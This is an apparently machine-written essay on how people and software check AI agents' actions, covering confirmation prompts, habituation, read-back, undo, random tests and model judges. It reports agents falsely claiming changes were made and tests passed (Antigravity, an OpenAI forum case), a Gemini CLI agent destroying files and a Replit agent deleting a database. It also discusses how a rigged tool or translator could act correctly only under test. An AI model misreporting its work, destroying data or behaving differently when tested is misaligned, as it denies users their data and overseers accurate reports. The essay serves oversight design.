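Even an accurate confirmation prevents a mistake only if the person reading it notices that something is wrong. On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank handled a payment to lenders to the cosmetics firm Revlon. According to the case summary on Midpage, a legal research site, the bank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest but also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

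Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the case in New York, explained how this happened in a February 2021 ruling. In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter a repayment of the entire loan and divert the principal to an internal "wash account". This meant entering the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The contractor who set up the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL. A second contractor, who checked the entry, and a Citibank manager, who gave final approval, also thought that one field was enough.

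Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning was true, but it didn't include the amount. The staff meant to send $7.8 million, so they would have expected the same warning for a correct payment. The poor confirmation for the newspaper has the same flaw, because "This will stop your monthly payments" is true of both a pause and a cancellation.

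Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million. The dispute over the other $500 million lasted until December 2022, when the bank settled with all ten lenders (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020).

A warning that included the amount, $894 million, would probably have stopped the payment. But most errors are less striking, and many people don't read what they approve.

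### Altered ballots in a mock election

In some US polling places, voters make their choices on a touchscreen ballot marking device, which prints them on a paper ballot. Voters are supposed to check the paper before feeding it into a scanner. If malware changes what the machine prints, only the voter can catch the change, because an audit would rely on the same incorrect paper ballots.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice errors on their printed ballots. They set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people, telling them the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. The ballot had 13 races from the city's 2018 election. The machine's screen summarized each person's choices correctly, but the printed ballot was wrong in one race.

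A voter checking a ballot is in a similar position to someone confirming an action on a generated panel. Both have made a choice that a machine has put into another form, and both have to check that the two match. The ballot is easier to check in that it has no hidden consequences like the newspaper's £14 fee. It is harder in that the error is in one race out of 13 and the voter has already finished the main task, whereas a confirmation appears before the action and can concern a single subscription.

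Without any special help, 40% of participants looked at their printed ballot for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Bernhard and colleagues then tried several ways to improve this:

| Help given | People | Reported the error to a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 6.7% |
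| At the scanner: the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| At the scanner: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the "official record" reminder | 13 | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question about reviewing | 21 | 85.7% |

Only the last combination raised reporting by a statistically significant amount. The sign had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. Of the people told that the paper ballot was the official record, 92% examined it, but only 16% reported the error.

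The groups with lists were small, and a mock election has no real stakes, but voters at a real polling place also did little checking. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study there by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks, in which half the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots and the other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

Most people seem able to notice a wrong confirmation if they check it. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, concluded that most people can verify a printed ballot but don't. Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to compare their ballots with the list they had used to vote, and they made four errors in 1,440 contests. People are good at this comparison when they are required to do it and have their original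 choice in writing. A host can provide the written choice by keeping the words "You clicked 'Pause'" in the confirmation.

### Habituation

People vote a few times a year at most, but someone working with an AI agent may see dozens of confirmations in a day. People respond less to a sight or sound as it is repeated, an effect known as habituation.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions. The drop was smaller for warnings whose appearance changed.

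*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) examined behavior as well as brain activity, because a drop in brain activity may only mean that a familiar message takes less effort to recognize, not that people make worse decisions. In a five-day laboratory experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings declined over the week and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower when the warnings varied in appearance.

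Anthropic found a similar decline in a test of Claude Code. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness could explain some of the drop.

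The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, where a bad command could destroy something they needed. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with its automatic checker, which caught far more of the same commands. Even so, the testers caught one in seven, which is low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

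### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier article put the figure at 93%. In both articles, Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that people have stopped paying attention.

The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. Someone who catches only 13.6% of the wrong requests and accepts everything else would approve 99.9%. Both rates are higher than 97%, and they differ by less than one percentage point. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests were wrong, and one way to know is to plant errors.

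Other evidence does point to fatigue. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Some people avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had set the agent to run without asking, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, such as one that showed the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do.

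Claude Code users are much less likely to approve when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach. But the figure shows that people using the same product will sometimes disagree when asked about something they have an opinion on.

### How many errors people catch when supervising agents

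*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what is in the file.

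Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They were split into four groups, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
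| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last version showed the user's original restriction beside a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganizing the information may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the estimated effect ranged from a decrease of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8.

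People using the best version still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though the conditions should have made them suspicious. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, as may be more typical of everyday use, they would probably catch a smaller share of them.

Errors in finished work are no easier to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

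A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to doubt that one bad experience with a cancelled newspaper would make someone check later confirmations.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that displays its plan and a record of its actions. Twelve people used it to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent hadn't found the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

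The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people judged whether an agent's answers were correct, using the old display for some and the new one for others. They judged 77% correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study this size. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this higher confidence, because they were based on the agent's own account of what it had done.

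People do even worse when an attacker has taken control of the agent and the information they receive is false. In an experiment with 303 people, only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong (Li, Dai et al., 2026, *Are You Sure?*).

### Comparing the remedies

Asking less often is the obvious response to habituation, but fewer questions don't automatically get better answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. (In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.)

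The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Users had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

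Timing may matter more than the number of questions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that asked for confirmation only at the end of a task with agents that also asked at calculated points along the way. The 48 participants finished 13.54% faster with the extra questions because they could correct an error before the agent built on it, and 81% preferred being asked along the way. A few more interruptions can therefore save time in long tasks, but a click on "Pause" offers little chance to correct an error partway through, unless a computer-use agent has to work through several pages to carry it out.

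Both the brain scans and the field experiment support changing a confirmation's appearance, which takes the user almost no extra time. But people may then find it harder to recognize a genuine confirmation, and if every one looks different, a generated panel could more easily imitate one. A host could keep a fixed frame around its confirmations and vary only the layout or color inside.

Good evidence also supports making users do something with the important text. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested security dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky option to direct attention to a particular field. Depending on the design, users had to wait, move the pointer across the text or type it out. In one experiment, participants saw many dialogs with nothing useful in the field, then one with critical information there. Those who saw the blocking designs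 were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog.

Typing a confirmation helps only if the host chooses words that would reveal the error. If a user expects to change their newspaper subscription but the action would cancel it, typing "cancel" would help them notice the error. Typing "newspaper" would achieve little, because they already expect to act on that subscription. Similarly, typing the total amount might have alerted Citibank's staff, but typing the borrower's name wouldn't have. Typing takes several seconds and quickly becomes irritating, so it suits only rare actions with serious consequences. If it became routine, people would probably learn to copy the word without thinking.

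The evidence for adding only a delay is weaker. Voters who noticed the altered ballot took an average of 121 seconds between printing and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for the others. But that difference includes the time they spent dealing with the error, and people who choose to check carefully may differ from people who are forced to wait. A delay also slows people down when the action is correct. With a five-second delay, someone who sees 20 confirmations a day would wait 100 seconds in total, and would spend some of that time looking at another window.

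Showing only what differs from the request would make a confirmation shorter. None of these experiments tested exactly that, but the ballot study and the invoice scenario both support putting the original instruction next to the proposed action. A confirmation for the newspaper could contain just two lines:

> You chose: pause, then resume at £9 a month
>
> This will: cancel, with a £14 fee to rejoin

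The list of differences takes only a few seconds to read. But if the software overlooks a difference, an empty list would falsely reassure the user, much as the green check marks may have done. The host should therefore always display the operation itself, even when the list is empty.

A second person helps only if they don't share the first person's mistake. At Citibank, two people checked the first person's entry, but all three misunderstood Flexcube in the same way. A reviewer who compared the instruction to pay $7.8 million with the total leaving the bank could have caught the error without knowing what any of the fields did. This kind of review at least doubles the staff time and delays the payment until a reviewer is available. That is reasonable for a bank, but few people will find someone to review a £9 subscription.

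### Blame and the user's own choices

A confirmation also affects who takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people with little control over an automated system can end up bearing responsibility for its failures, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the newspaper's customer complains about the £14, the company behind the assistant can point to a log showing that the customer approved the cancellation, even if the company knows from its own tests that most people would have approved it without noticing the error.

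Users may be too quick to blame themselves. In the ballot study, 44 people wrote in the exit survey that their ballot had changed, and five of them thought they might have made the mistake themselves. A person who discovers a month after clicking a button that their subscription was cancelled is even less likely to remember exactly what the screen showed.

The argument for keeping confirmations is that some decisions should be left to the user. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues disagreed about what a correct answer was. An aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest or the weekend price. One of the three also asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, received five of the six, and considered that good enough. Some people changed their goals after seeing the first results. A more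 accurate model couldn't have settled these questions without asking the user.

The newspaper involves a similar choice. For a one-month trip, cancelling saves £9 and then costs £14, so the user would be £5 better off leaving the subscription alone. But a user who was already thinking of giving up the paper might prefer to cancel. A host can reasonably ask which they want, but it shouldn't ask them to check the account number in the tool call, because software can do that more reliably.

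Dividing the work this way would leave users with fewer confirmations, and in each one they would state a preference instead of checking for errors. It would also affect how much weight an approval deserves in a dispute. A company could plant errors in its confirmations during tests with volunteers and publish the share they caught. If the volunteers approved the cancellation about as often as a genuine pause, a logged "yes" would be poor evidence that this customer had agreed to pay £14.

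## Trial runs, read-back, random tests and undo

A logged "yes" may be poor evidence of what the user agreed to, but the user's account is better evidence of what happened. A successful cancellation changes a newspaper subscription from open to closed, whatever words the button, the event and the confirmation used. Software can check for that change by running the operation on a copy of the account first, or by checking the real account just after the real operation.

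### Trial runs on a copy

In a trial run, the host copies the underlying system, runs the proposed operation on the copy, and lists everything that changed. If the newspaper allowed this, the list might be:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Open | Closed |
| Monthly charge | £9 | £0 |
| Fee to rejoin | £0 | £14 |
| Saved crosswords | 212 | 0 |

The host needed no advance information about the crosswords. A formal rule catches only the side effects that its author's description covers, but a trial run shows every change in the copied data, including hidden state. Someone still has to decide which changes matter.

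The fee appears only if the newspaper stores it with the account. If it is only in the terms and conditions, the host can still find it by running "Pause" and then "Resume" on the copy and comparing the starting and final balances. If the subscription had been cancelled, the final balance would be £14 lower. The same test would work for the other three subscriptions, without anyone having to know what kind of charge to look for.

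Trial runs are easiest with files and databases. Many databases can run a change inside a transaction, report the result and then discard it. But a host can't copy an account that the newspaper holds, so the newspaper would have to offer a trial mode. Any copy used for a trial also has to be isolated from outside systems, or a trial payment will transfer real money. The list can show an email that would be sent, but not its consequences.

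The host should recheck the relevant facts just before the actual run and confirm afterwards that the run took place. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity describes accepting a set of changes to several files. The agent reported that it had made the changes and that the tests had passed, but when the user checked the disk independently, none of the new files existed. The agent later said it had treated a shadow copy of the files as the real ones. This is one user's account, and a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the disk check didn't depend on it.

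### Read-back and the Gemini CLI loss

That user's check was a read-back, a query to the underlying system after an action to see what changed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files on 21 July 2025 because an agent skipped this step.

Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line. A news article in the database, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), tells what happened. Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one inside it. The agent correctly pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating the new folder first. The command to create it failed, but the agent didn't notice and began moving files. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead.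 With invented names, the sequence was:

```
mkdir new_folder          fails, so there is no folder
move a.txt new_folder     a.txt is now a file called "new_folder"
move b.txt new_folder     b.txt replaces it
move c.txt new_folder     c.txt replaces b.txt
```

Each file overwrote the one before, so only the last survived. Gupta blames the missing "read-after-write" check. Listing the folder's contents after the first command would have taken a fraction of a second and shown that there was nowhere to move the files.

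A read-back has to come before any step that relies on the previous one, because a listing at the end would have revealed the loss but not prevented it. A computer-use agent using the newspaper's website should confirm that it has opened the right subscription before it presses anything on that page.

The result also has to come through a channel that the translator doesn't control. A translator that mistakenly treats the newspaper as paused will report that it is paused. *Bug report : Incorrect file-creation confirmation when generated CSV was not actually created*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent that concluded its file existed after commands returned success codes, although the folder listing was empty or unusable. The host should run the query itself, with fixed code, and count a missing answer as a failure.

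The host would fetch the newspaper account and compare it with the expected result of a paused subscription, no charge and no fee to resume. It would find a closed subscription and a £14 fee, and could tell the user within seconds instead of a month later. This check also fails if the newspaper's server returns "paused" for a closed subscription, because it relies on the same server. A bank statement or a confirmation email from the newspaper is more independent but arrives later. Some services also take a while to update, so the host may have to check several times. Until the host has an answer, the panel should display "Waiting for the newspaper to confirm", not "Paused".

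### Undo, delay and compensation

A read-back that finds an error is most useful if someone can still reverse the operation. There are three ways to do this. Undo restores the earlier state, delay holds the operation back so the user can withdraw it, and compensation runs a new operation that offsets the old one.

| Action | What can be done about a mistake |
|---|---|
| Renaming a file | Undo |
| Deleting a file | Undo, if a copy exists |
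| Sending an email | Delay, before it leaves |
| Paying by card | Compensation, if the shop gives a refund |
| Cancelling the newspaper | Compensation, for £14 |
| Sending cryptocurrency | Delay, or the recipient's goodwill |

Some actions allow none of the three once they have taken effect. Nobody can make a recipient forget a medical record, recover a deleted file that has no copy, take back a bid after the auction has closed, or undo a burglar's entry through a door that a smart lock opened. For these actions, every check has to come before the operation.

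An undo button helps only if the user has a reason to press it. Some email services hold each message for a few seconds, which is long enough to notice a missing attachment. It isn't long enough for the newspaper subscription, because the panel shows "Paused" and £37, as the user expected. It would be better to delay the cancellation until the day before the next payment. The user pays nothing extra, and in the meantime the host can send a plain message that the subscription is about to close.

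Undo can also fail. In the forum post *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reported that the tool's Undo neither restored the files nor displayed an error. A reply said the problem couldn't be reproduced. _Z11 suggested, among other things, a recoverable checkpoint before any batch of edits and an automatic stop when many files suddenly become empty, neither of which depends on a model detecting its own mistake.

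The host should keep the checkpoint and restore it with ordinary code, because an agent may fail to reverse its own work. When Gupta asked Gemini CLI to do so, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed. A week earlier, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder, but the data was eventually recovered.

### The Benaloh challenge

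Read-back and undo deal with one click at a time. Testing in advance can show how often a translator makes mistakes, as long as the translator handles test clicks the same way as real ones. The problem is worse with voting machines, because a rigged machine that can detect a test can work correctly during the test and still miscount votes in the election.

In the mid-2000s, the cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed a solution now known as the Benaloh challenge. The voting machine must commit to its encoding of a vote before the voter tells it whether to cast that vote or test it.

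1. The voter chooses a candidate on the screen.
2. The machine encrypts the choice using a random number, and prints a short code computed from the result. It can't change the encrypted vote now without the code giving it away.
3. The voter decides whether to cast the vote or test it.
4. If the voter casts it, the encrypted vote goes into the count. The voter can look for its code on a public list later.
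5. If the voter tests it, the machine reveals the random number. An independent program encrypts the chosen candidate with the same number and compares the codes. If they differ, the machine encrypted something else. Election staff discard the tested vote, which is no longer secret, and the voter starts again.

Voters never have to read the encrypted vote, and only a few of them have to run a test. If voters test 5% of encrypted votes at random and the machine alters 100 votes, the chance that none of the altered votes is tested is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Checking a printed ballot protects only the person who checks it, and few people in the mock election checked theirs effectively.

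A host could copy the procedure for a generated interface:

1. The host sends the translator an event. It comes either from the user's click or from a test click that the host has invented.
2. The translator returns a tool call, and the host stores it. Nothing has run yet.
3. If the click was real, the host runs exactly that call.
4. If it was a test, the host runs the call on a copy, compares the changes with the expected result, and discards everything.

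Test clicks must look real for this to work, with believable names, prices and times, and a believable conversation before them. The host could build them from past clicks, with the users' permission, and change the identifying details. Even an honest translator might behave differently on a tidy test account than in a long, confusing conversation.

The analogy with voting fails in several ways. For example, any computer can calculate the one correct encryption of a vote for a given random number, but a person has to write down the expected result of a test click on "Pause".

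A computer-use agent can't commit to a complete operation in advance either, because it chooses each step after seeing the page that the last one produced. There is no complete operation to store, so the host would have to test the agent on a copy of the whole website.

The commitment also covers only the tool call. A newspaper whose `pause_subscription` tool secretly cancels subscriptions can have the tool pause them correctly whenever the account number belongs to a tester.

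The host has an advantage over the voter because it can read every tool call. Election officials can't open every encrypted vote, because opening a vote destroys its secrecy. A host has no reason to test only a sample of clicks if the check is quick, such as comparing the operation's name with the button's label. Random tests make sense for checks that take more time or effort, such as a trial run on a copy or an opinion from someone who knows how newspaper subscriptions work.

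### How many tests are enough

If a translator makes an error at rate `p`, a single test misses it with probability `1 - p`. Independent tests multiply, so:

```
chance of seeing at least one error in n tests = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With an error rate of 1%, 20 tests have only an 18% chance of finding anything. To reach 95%, a tester needs:

| Error rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
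| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the error rate when no test fails. For small error rates, `(1 - p)^n` is close to `e^(-pn)`, which falls to 5% when `pn` is about 3. So after `n` tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about `3/n`. For 300 tests that limit is 1%, so a company with a million clicks a day could still have almost 10,000 errors a day.

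These figures assume that the check detects every error. If it detects only half of them, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the tester needs 598 tests instead of 299. If it never detects a particular kind of error, such as a fee that isn't in the copied data, no number of tests will reveal it.

### A new screen has no record

A developer can click the same button 299 times before releasing an app, and the result applies to everyone who uses that version. The subscriptions panel was generated when the user asked for it and may be gone after one click, so earlier tests apply to it only under one of two conditions.

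One way to make tests apply to later panels is to keep the mapping from events to operations fixed. If ordinary code turns `pause_subscription` into the same call on every panel, tests of that code apply to any later panel that sends the event, even if the model changes the layout and colors. The label is still new each time, so the host needs a separate guarantee that any button that sends this event has a suitable label.

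Alternatively, the tests can sample the generator's output. The tester collects 299 typical requests, has the model draw a panel for each, and clicks one button on each panel. If nothing goes wrong, the error rate for such requests is probably below 1%. This estimate applies to the model's panels in general, and it holds only until the company changes the model or its instructions.

Clicking 299 times on one panel isn't a substitute for testing different panels. If the model has connected the newspaper's button to cloud storage, every click on that button is wrong. Even if every click is right, the tester still knows almost nothing about the next panel.

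Random sampling also tends to miss rare situations. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves a provider that doesn't allow pauses. A sample of 299 requests has only a 26% chance of including at least one. Testers should look for such cases deliberately, for example by removing one operation at a time from the list of tools and checking whether the translator refuses the request or substitutes something else.

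### Right once and right every time

Experiments can partly answer how much the wording and details of a request matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and had each of 18 models answer every question six times. From the answers, they calculated the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a group, are all right.

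| Model | One answer right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Small differences in the first column become large ones in the second. Astra leads Opus by 6.6 percentage points on one answer and by 29.4 points on 16 answers.

The drop would be even steeper if errors occurred independently. A model that is right 97.8% of the time would then get 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. Astra did much better because most of its errors are on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions it answered correctly only sometimes.

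The groups also show that a model can answer one question correctly and still fail a similar one. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a group, it usually missed only one of the four questions. A tester who sees the translator pause music correctly shouldn't assume that it will pause the newspaper correctly. Spreading tests over many providers, wordings and layouts is better than repeating the same few.

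These percentages don't apply directly to clicks. The models had no tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Translating a click on "Pause" may be easier than counting mugs. But anyone who buys a translator because it scored 98% should expect a noticeably lower score over a week of use.

### Random clicking with Quickstrom

Hundreds of tests are practical only if software runs them. *Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) describes a tool that clicks through a web application at random and checks whether the application ever breaks a rule. In ordinary browser testing, a developer scripts both the clicks and the expected result. With Quickstrom, the developer writes only the rules, which state what should always be true, and the tool generates hundreds of interactions.

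The rules use a form of temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. One example is that nobody should reach the finances page without logging in. A single bad sequence of clicks disproves this rule. Another is that a menu should never stay disabled forever, which is harder, because no test lasts forever. Quickstrom lets the developer attach numbers:

```
always[100]  eventually[5]  menuEnabled
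```

The tool checks at least 100 states, and from each one it looks at at least five states before concluding that the menu is stuck. Without these minimums, a test that ended while the menu was briefly disabled would report a false error.

O'Connor and Wickström tried Quickstrom on TodoMVC, a to-do list that programmers have built in many web frameworks so that others can compare the frameworks. Quickstrom found bugs in more than a third of the versions according to the paper's introduction, and in almost half according to its abstract. Either figure is high for versions of a small application that has a written specification, especially since programmers published them as examples.

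Some rules would apply to almost any generated panel, so nobody would have to write them for each one. For example, the total should always equal the sum of the active rows, a click in one row shouldn't change another row, and every click should lead to a visible change or a message. A host could check these rules on a copy of the accounts while the panel loads.

But Quickstrom checks only what a user can see, so it would pass a panel that marks a cancelled newspaper subscription as "Paused". The host could also read a few values directly from the accounts, such as the balance and the fee to rejoin, and write rules about them.

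### Agents that test interfaces

A computer-use agent can test a screen without written rules by working out what each control should do. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 web applications made by Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. For each application, the agent received the description, listed what to test, and then ran the tests.

The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, found a third of the defects, and only about a quarter of the defects it reported were real. The lists covered 76% to 83% of the functions that human testers had listed, but only 40% to 54% of the unstated constraints, such as the rule that two people can't book the same room at the same time. The rule that a paused subscription can resume at no charge is the same kind of constraint.

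Newer agents do better on a different test. For *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications, half of which were AI-generated imitations of products such as Gmail. They based the defects on 3,595 real bug fixes and replayed each defect on a clean and a faulty copy to confirm that it was visible. The agents received only the running application, with no description, and could take up to 300 actions. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the defects. The same model with simpler software around it found 42.1%, and five other models found between 6.3% and 27.4%.

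Claude Code reached 94.7% of the defects, so finding the right screen was rarely the problem. Agents often saw an error and treated it as normal. One converted 421 to Roman numerals, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter was working normally. Another clicked on "Alex John" in a list of contacts, landed in Taylor's chat, and typed "Hello Taylor!" A third created an item, saw that the form stayed open, and assumed this was meant to let users create several.

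Defects that appear only on a later screen were the hardest to find. Claude Code found half of them, though there were only eight. The newspaper's £14 fee is an extreme case because the later screen appears a month afterwards.

More agents wouldn't necessarily find the remaining defects. All seven missed the same 18, and the six with the simpler software together found fewer than Claude Code alone. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) had more success by giving agents different habits. They studied 1,500 records of human testers and defined nine types of tester, such as one who works methodically through the main functions and one who types invalid values. Agents with these habits found more crashes and functional bugs than an agent without them. In an alarm clock app, the methodical agent found that editing a switched-off alarm could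 make it impossible to turn on or delete.

Telling the agent what to expect should help more. *WebTestPilot* (2026) turns a written specification into formal conditions that the agent checks as it goes, and reports high precision and recall. Wang and colleagues point out that its test covered only four applications, with one artificial bug for each requirement. For a generated panel, the conditions could come from the human-written definitions of "pause", "pay" and "delete".

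An agent that needs 300 actions can't check a panel in the seconds before it appears, so it is better suited to testing a sample of panels overnight. Repairs then seem easy, since Claude Code fixed 67 of the 69 defects it had found.

### Models that judge the result

After a test run finishes, researchers often use a language model to judge whether it succeeded. The checkers in DeAction and Chrome instead judge an action before it happens.

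On average, these judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on hospital paperwork, GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, the same rate at which the reviewers agreed with one another. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), another model agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 individual decisions about computer-use agents.

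Agreement can be much lower on why a run failed. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies examined 150 runs and sorted failures into agent mistakes, scoring software mistakes and impossible tasks. They disagreed about the verdict or the category in 74 runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) attributes the difficulty of judging computer-use agents partly to the length of their runs, which can take hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before.

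Wrongly passing a failed run has very different consequences from wrongly rejecting a successful one. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people labelled 100 runs, of which 44 had succeeded and 56 had failed. The strictest judge, a Claude Sonnet model, wrongly passed only two of the 56 failures, but it also rejected 12 of the 44 successes. Another judge wrongly passed 10 of the failures.

The strict judge suits a benchmark, where most runs may fail and nobody wants inflated scores. It would work badly on live clicks. If 100 of 10,000 clicks went wrong, it would catch about 96 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms.

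Judges that work from screenshots can also misread them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image, and longer reasoning hardly helped with this. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

A model judging a screenshot of the subscriptions panel would approve it even if it read every detail correctly, because the row is grey and the total is right. Given the newspaper's own record, the model might notice that it says "Closed" instead of "Paused". Ordinary code can make the same comparison faster and without false alarms, so a model is worth using only where nobody has written down the expected result.
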